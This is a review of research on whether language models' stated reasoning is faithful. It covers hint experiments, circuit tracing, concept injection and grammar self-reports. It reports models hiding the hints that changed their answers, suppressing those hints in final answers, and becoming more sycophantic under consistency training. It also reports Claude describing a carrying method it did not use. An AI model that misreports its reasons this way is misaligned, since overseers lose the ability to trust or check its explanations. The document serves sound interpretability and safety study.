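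Suppose a prompt hints at option C on 100 questions. Thirty answers switch to C, and 12 of those acknowledge the hint, so the acknowledgement rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 answers are excluded because nothing shows that the hint affected them. A few of the 30 might have switched anyway. If asking again without the hint moves three answers to C, the hint caused only about 27 of the switches, and the rate could be as high as 12/27, or 44%.

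Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) extended the method to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

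Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. One kind of hint, which moved the wrong answer to first place, rarely had any effect. The other five kinds added text and switched 10,276 of 29,880 answers (about 34%). Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of those cases (69.7%). The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

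Young also used a second method, which searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to three other models. The table compares the two.

| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
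| A metadata tag contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Models acknowledged the professor hint most often according to the second method, but that hint had the second-lowest acknowledgement rate when Claude judged the responses. The results differ mainly because a model can mention a hint without admitting that it mattered. For example, a chain of thought that says "the professor thinks B, but let me work it out" and then argues for B contains the telltale word, but doesn't tell the reader that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

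The definition may also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young adds that his hints were more explicit and that the model may have changed between the studies, so the higher score doesn't show that reasoning models have become more honest.

The result also depends on which text the researcher reads. A rough keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as models suppressing what they had recognised. That may be true of some, but the prompt told them to select one option, and a model that replies with little more than "B" has left out all its reasons, not just the one that would look bad.

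Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure. Eleven leading models mentioned a hint in 20.7% of trials. Among the models with more than a few dozen trials, the rate ranged from 2% for GPT-5.2 to 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But these rates count every trial with a hint, including those in which the hint didn't affect the answer and so didn't need to be mentioned.

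When Mehta asked afterwards, the models said in 99.4% of trials that they had noticed the hint. He concludes that they had chosen not to report it. However, his question mentioned hints directly and the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could have found it only then. When models were instructed beforehand to report any hints, they did so in 100% of trials with a hint, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials without one. Mehta detected acknowledgements by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice". If he used the same search on the trials without hints, it would have counted "I notice no hints" as a false report, so the true rate of false reports may be lower. The instruction also reduced accuracy by 15.9 percentage points, so it changed the answers as well as the explanations.

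### What does silence about a hint show?

Barez, Wu and colleagues state the pessimistic view in the title of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025). Hint experiments support this view because the chains of thought can look like complete derivations. A reader who sees a model produce an argument for option C cannot tell that it would have produced one for A if the prompt had not mentioned a professor.

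One reply is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Suppose a model says Derek didn't break the rule. The researcher adds that a lawyer thinks he did, and the model changes its verdict, explaining that the sign says "no dogs". The lawyer's opinion may have led the model to give the wording more weight, and the wording may then have determined the verdict. If so, the explanation is incomplete but not false. A researcher could use it to predict correctly that the model will say Bill's monkey was allowed if the lawyer's remark stays in the prompt, but not to predict what the model would say about Derek without the remark.

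A researcher can test this reply by asking about Bill while keeping the remark in the prompt. If the model says that Bill broke the rule too, the wording did not decide its answer, and the explanation looks like a defence of the lawyer's verdict. If the model answers as predicted, the omission may not matter to someone studying how a model interprets signs, but it will be the main concern for someone who worries that users can talk a model into a verdict.

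A model's explanation can also be accurate when it leaves out a correct hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The model might have found the correct answer without the helpful hint, in which case the hint wouldn't be the reason for its answer.

Mayne and colleagues raise a different objection, that hint experiments work only while hints can still mislead models. They expect this weakness to disappear as models improve. The open models in Young's study still had it, though several came out in late 2025 or early 2026. However, his hints were unusually blunt, and a model may be right to give some weight to a professor's opinion.

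The positive results from Mayne and colleagues are compatible with the negative results from hint experiments. Their test changes factors that an explanation would normally include, such as a patient's age or cholesterol, and that the models had no obvious reason to misreport. Hint experiments test for influences that a model might have learned not to mention. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score is an average and doesn't guarantee that any single explanation is safe to rely on. An explanation can therefore help predict how a model treats similar cases and still omit the influence that a safety researcher most wants to find.

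### How far the measures agree

Different tests can produce different results for the same models. Young reports that Parcalabescu and Frank found this when they ran several tests on the same data. In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank argue that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether its explanations are faithful to its inner workings. Two models with identical outputs would get identical scores even if they worked differently inside.

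Siegel and colleagues report figures for three measures that use the same inserted words and explanations. An earlier score uses the change in the model's probabilities, and the phi coefficient simplifies it by using only whether the model's answer changed. Across all their settings, the phi coefficient explained 92% of the variation in the earlier score, while the original mention rate explained 6%. Replacing the change in probabilities with a yes-or-no change of answer therefore made little difference to the results, but ignoring irrelevant mentions, as the mention rate does, made a large difference.

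Studies also differ on whether larger models are more faithful. Siegel and colleagues tested whether explanations mention influential words and found that larger models are more faithful. Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help someone predict the model's next answer. They found the same pattern within the Qwen 3 family but no clear trend among the proprietary models. In Young's study, size explained about 7% of the variation in how often models acknowledged hints. These results are compatible because the tests measure different skills, so a claim that one model is more faithful than another is incomplete unless it specifies the test.

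### Training models to pass

If a researcher can score explanations automatically, she can also train a model to improve its score. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with hints and with ordinary variations on a question. In the hint version, the model answers a question with a hint and again without it. A second model, the simulator, reads the answer given with the hint and its chain of thought, then tries to predict the answer given without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its chain of thought to be more open about the hint, stopping when the simulator predicts correctly or after ten attempts. Training then makes the successful chains more likely and the misleading ones less likely.

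The score has to penalise false confessions as well as omissions, so Hase and Potts used

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false alarm rate))

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies, and the false alarm rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. If a model's chains attributed every answer to the cue, recall and the false alarm rate would both be 1, and the score would be 0.

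On four datasets, training raised the score of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 31 to 48 points. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. Describing the test to a model helped much less.

In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last donut when her husband had said he was saving it, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model noted her opinion, argued that the offence was minor and answered no. After training, it still answered no, but it wrote that people would typically judge this unacceptable and admitted that it was answering no to fit her view.

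The model also became more open about six kinds of cue that were not used in training, and a smaller model trained on one set of questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three others. But the training barely worked for cues against an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. In the experiment on these cues, Qwen3 235B went from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an option but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one.

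The method helped far less with ordinary variations, such as asking the same question about something else. Accuracy rose by about two points, and on two of the four datasets the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning becoming more informative. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between the two kinds of training. Training a model to mention the hints it used therefore gives little reason to expect that its explanations will show whether it used "contains a digit" or "the last item is a digit".

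Plunkett and colleagues (2025) worked with preferences that they knew in advance. As Hase and Potts describe it, they trained models to report the preference functions behind their choices, for instance between hypothetical condos. To see how this works, suppose that a model chooses whichever condo has the higher score on

score = 3 × (natural light) + 1 × (floor area)

Suppose a model has been trained to give light three times as much weight as area. If the model reports that weighting, the report is accurate, and a researcher can grade it without a simulator. However, the researcher has to know the weights. If nobody instilled the preferences, the researcher would first have to estimate the weights from the model's choices, as Nunes and colleagues did for the wording and purpose of a rule.

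Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, want to make this kind of training general. Developers normally reward each answer separately. Pres and colleagues propose adding a reward for how well a group of answers fits together:

maximise L(θ) + λ × E[φ(x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₙ)]

L is the usual training objective for a model with parameters θ, the x's are related inputs and the y's are the model's answers to them. Here φ is a consistency score, not the correlation used earlier. It could be 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't, for example. λ is the weight given to consistency. Faithful self-description is a special case in which one input is a question about the model's behaviour, and the model's answers to the other inputs show whether its description is accurate.

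The usual objective has to stay in the formula because consistency alone is too easy to achieve. A model that labels every string True and says "my rule is that everything is True" is consistent but useless. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more sycophantic.

If a model says "contains a digit" but follows "the last item is a digit", consistency training can either correct its description or change how it labels strings. Pres and colleagues welcome both, since the second is a way for a model to improve itself. Either change would make the trained model's explanations more useful for predicting its answers. But if training changed the labelling, the explanation is true only of the trained model and doesn't describe how the original decided.

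## Do stated reasons match what the model's activations show?

Suppose a model answers 125 to 68 + 57 and explains that it carried the 1. Its other answers may not show whether the explanation is true, because every correct method gives the same sums. Mistakes would help, since a model that sometimes fails to carry from the ones column will give answers that are ten too low, and only on sums that need that carry. But if the model makes no mistakes, a researcher has to look at its activations, the intermediate results of its computation.

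### Features and interventions

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers. Individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually does several unrelated jobs. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that tend to go with one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. If the pattern is a list v of the same length as the activations h, a simple measure of how strongly it is present is

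h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a circuit as a graph of part of a model's computation. Its nodes are features or components of the model, and its edges show how information flows between them.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, drew graphs of this kind for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They trained a "replacement model" to imitate much of its internal processing with 30 million features, and labelled features by looking at texts that activate them. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to the answer. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, use a similar technique and give the contribution of feature s to a later feature t as

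contribution = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

Such a graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it with interventions, changing a feature inside the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph showed features for Texas as an intermediate step. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This counterfactual test shows that the model used the state to find the capital, although it never wrote "Texas" and also had a shortcut that skipped this step.

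### How Claude adds 36 and 59

To find the features involved in addition, the researchers gave Claude all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. One feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which is true of 200 of the sums.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit by combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "the sum ends in 5", much as a person remembers that 6 + 9 is 15. Together, the two results give 95.

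This works without carrying because numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is enough to pick out the right one. The estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so it rules out 85, the answer someone would get by adding the columns and forgetting to carry.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They also traced the answer it had given in that conversation and found the same features as when it was given only the sum, so the conversation had not made the model add differently.

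The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8. This is strong evidence that such features supply the last digit, but weaker evidence about the path that estimates the sum.

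The evidence that Claude did not carry is weaker than the evidence for the two paths it used. The researchers put the differences between the replacement model and Claude into "error nodes" that nobody can interpret, and they removed minor features from the graph. Either step could have hidden a carrying mechanism, although the two paths can produce the answer without one. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model drew on particular earlier tokens. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

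### A false report or an answer to a different question?

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Claude has no insight into how it adds. They suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while a separate process directly shaped the circuits it uses to add. This account gives no reason to expect Claude's explanations to match those circuits.

But Claude was asked "Briefly, how did you get that?", which a teacher might ask to find out whether a pupil can justify the answer. Claude's reply is a good explanation of how to add 36 and 59. It is also partly right as a report of what the model did, since the model used the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. However, the graph contains nothing that corresponds to the carried 1 or the sum of the tens.

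To decide between these readings, a researcher could tell the model that she wants to know what it computed before it answered, not the method taught in school. She could also describe several procedures and ask which one it used. If the model still claimed to have carried the 1, it would be harder to argue that it was answering a different question.

A correct reply would also be hard to interpret. The account of the two paths has been online since March 2025, so a newer model could have learned it in training and repeated it without any access to its own activations.

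### Noticing an inserted concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* requires a model's report on its internal state to be accurate and to depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model also must not have worked out its state by reading its own earlier output. Researchers can test for this by changing the state themselves, a method called concept injection.

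To get a pattern for "bread", the experimenter records the activations just before the model answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. She then adds this pattern, v, to the activations h in another conversation:

h′ = h + α × v

Here α sets the strength of the injection. In the main experiment, researchers told the model in the prompt that they might inject a thought, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The regular Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

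The injection might simply make the model more likely to talk about bread, and the model might claim to detect a thought only because that lets it do so. To test this, another version of the prompt let the model discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1's detection rate was still 18%. Injections also didn't make it more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. However, the experiments verify only that the model detected an injected concept and named it correctly. If the model adds that the thought felt "overly intense", it may be making that up.

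Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At its best layer, Llama 3.1 405B detected an injection in 31.7% of its coherent answers but named the right concept in only 12.9%. Qwen3 235B detected an injection in up to 53.9%, depending on the layer, but never named the right concept in more than 13.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about three-quarters of the time, whereas a model that could partly read the injected concept should make related mistakes, such as "cake" for "bread".

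Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify what it is. They attribute the correct names to the injection itself, because adding the pattern for "bread" makes a model more likely to write "bread". They also put the concept word in the model's earlier reply, where the model could read it. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points in Qwen but detection by at most 11.4, which suggests that naming and detection depend on different processes.

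Even the detections need careful controls, because a simple count of yes answers would exaggerate the effect. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to answer yes when asked whether the experimenter had injected a thought into a different model as when asked about itself. At one of the better settings, it claimed in 29% of cases to feel as though it had hands. It detected its own injected thoughts more often than that, so some effect remained.

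Training seems to matter a great deal to whether models can detect concepts injected into their activations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected injected concepts at moderate rates, with no false positives, across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when models answered as the assistant they had been trained to play, which suggests that the ability comes largely from this later training and not from learning to predict text. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with only 7 billion parameters learned to name injected concepts that it had not encountered in its training.

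These experiments show that a model's report can depend on its activations, which refutes the claim that it can only imitate human explanations. But to explain its answers on the labelled strings, the model would have to do more than notice something odd. It would have to report whether the position of the digit mattered, which means reporting a step in its own computation. An injected concept, by contrast, comes from outside and plays no part in solving a problem.

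### Which concepts can a model put into words?

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for concepts that a model has ready to express while it works. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the tool measures an activation's average effect on the model's later output across many contexts. If an activation pattern generally makes the model more likely to write "France" at some later point, the lens labels it "France", even if the model doesn't write the word this time.

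The researchers call the resulting set of patterns the J-space. In a commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe it as reportable and place it in a band of intermediate layers. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it could still converse normally but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. Claude doesn't use the J-space to speak fluently, recall simple facts or use correct grammar.

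If this is right, models should be better at explaining some rule-based tasks than others. When a model solves a puzzle by combining several concepts, it may have those concepts available to report, but it may have nothing comparable when it applies a rule automatically, as it does with grammar. Adding two-digit numbers could belong to either group, and the lens might help show which.

Researchers could also use the lens to check explanations. Suppose it detected the owner's wish to avoid disturbances just before a model gave its verdict on Derek, but the model's explanation mentioned only the wording of the sign. That would suggest, but not prove, that the explanation left out a reason, because a model can have a concept ready to express without using it.

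### Do answers about grammar reflect the model's own probabilities?

Grammar offers a way to test self-reports without interpreting any features, because a model's probabilities already show which sentences it prefers. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differ in one small respect, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". They measured each model's direct preference as

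direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked each model which sentence was better, or whether a sentence was acceptable, and calculated a stated preference from the probabilities of its replies.

Models usually favoured the grammatical sentence in both their stated preferences and their probabilities, but the two measures agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. For example, if each measure favoured the grammatical sentence in 90% of pairs, a kappa of 0.25 would mean they agreed on 86.5% of pairs, compared with 82% by chance. A model's stated preference is therefore a weak guide to which pairs its probabilities get wrong.

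Song and colleagues then tested whether a model's statements predict its own probabilities better than they predict another model's. They accounted for how similar the models were, since two models with nearly identical probabilities should be almost equally predictable. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. A model's statements predicted its own probabilities no better than similarity would explain. The result was the same when the researchers asked the models which of two words better continued a text, including texts made of random words. The researchers acknowledge that larger or proprietary models might do better.

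As with addition, the models may have answered a different question, since someone who asks whether a sentence is grammatical wants to know about English, not about the model's probabilities. When asked, models with at least 70 billion parameters chose the grammatical sentence more often than they assigned it the higher probability. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) also argues that probability is a poor proxy for grammaticality. If so, it may not be the right standard for judging what a model knows about grammar. But linguists who want to know which rules govern the sentences a model writes can't find out just by asking it about grammar.

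### Training a model to explain its own computation

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the results of experiments on a model's internals as an answer key for the predictions of a second model, the explainer. In one task, the original model reads "Paris is the capital of" while the researchers replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether the answer will change and, if so, to what. In another task, the explainer predicts how the original model would answer a multiple-choice question if the researchers removed a hint from it.

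The table shows how often three explainers got the whole prediction right for Qwen3 8B.

| Explainer | Replacing activations | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6% of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about half. Training greatly improved the predictions, and it helped more when the explainer began as a copy of the model it was explaining. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged access to their own computation.

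However, the explainer is not quite explaining itself, because training changes it while the model it describes stays the same. A copy also has an advantage in predicting the effect of a hint. It would probably give the same answer as the original model when there is no hint, so it could succeed by solving the question again, with no access to how the original used the hint.

A third task supports the idea that similarity is what matters. The explainer receives a feature from Llama 3.1 8B and describes what kind of text activates it. A model judge then compares the description with published labels and scores it out of 100. Llama 3 8B, a closely related model, did as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself (77.0 and 76.2), while Qwen3 8B scored 70.3. A related model's explanations are still useful to researchers, who care more about whether an explanation is accurate than about whether it counts as introspection.

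Hase and Potts trained on behaviour, which rewards explanations that predict a model's answers. Training on internal experiments can, in principle, also reward explanations that correctly describe the steps the model takes. But to teach a model to explain addition this way, researchers would first need to know how the model adds.

### Comparing circuits with written reasoning

Researchers can also compare a circuit with the model's chain of thought directly. Shen and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B on questions about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biology. For each sentence in a chain, they traced a small circuit from a few informative tokens and converted it to a list of numbers. They then built two graphs of the whole chain, one from the circuits and the other from the model's activations as it processed the sentences. A simplified version of their score is

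distance = α × (mismatch between links) + (1 − α) × (mismatch between sentences)

with the sentences of the two graphs matched to make the distance as small as possible. The weight α is between 0 and 1. A large distance is supposed to mean that the written reasoning is unfaithful.

The method classified 69% to 78% of the chains correctly, depending on the dataset, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged only the text. The circuits therefore seem to add information, but it is not clear that this information is about faithfulness. The labels used to score the method came from people who had looked for signs of unfaithful reasoning, such as steps that seemed to defend an answer already chosen, and who could not see how the model had decided. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies here too, because a method that agrees with people may have learned to recognise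 what looks unfaithful to them.

The graph that represents the written reasoning also comes from activations, so the method compares two views of the model's internals. Its result is a number that doesn't identify which rule the model followed or which sentence was false. The method also transferred poorly between algebra and the other three subjects. In most of these cases, a detector trained on a different dataset achieved less than half the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms) of one trained on the dataset being tested. This is a serious limitation for rule-based tasks, because algebra is the most clearly rule-based of the four subjects.

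### Labels and missing tasks

All of this work on features depends on good labels. Li and colleagues tested the published labels by having a language model predict when a feature is active from only the label and the text. Its predictions had an average correlation of just 0.43 with the feature's real activity. The trained explainer had learned from labels of the same kind, but its descriptions did slightly better, at 0.45. A circuit diagram with convincing labels can therefore be misleading, just as a convincing explanation from the model can.

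Feature labels are unusually easy to check for addition, because the researchers could test a label such as "6 + 9" on every pair of numbers below 100 and the rule gives an exact prediction for each pair. There is no comparable complete set of test cases for a feature labelled "the purpose of the sign". It might respond to any mention of restaurants, or to reasons in general, and a researcher would need many vignettes to distinguish these possibilities.

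Activation studies have also covered few of the tasks for which people most want a model's reasons. Lindsey and colleagues examined short sums, and Song and colleagues used probabilities to study grammar, but neither study involved a written prohibition or a grid puzzle. In the guide dog case, a researcher would first have to find features that respond to a rule's purpose across many rules, then suppress them and see whether the verdict on Derek changes. The researcher could also ask for the model's reason with and without the suppression. If the verdict changed from "he didn't break it" to "he did", but the model cited the wording both times, its explanation left out something that decided the answer.
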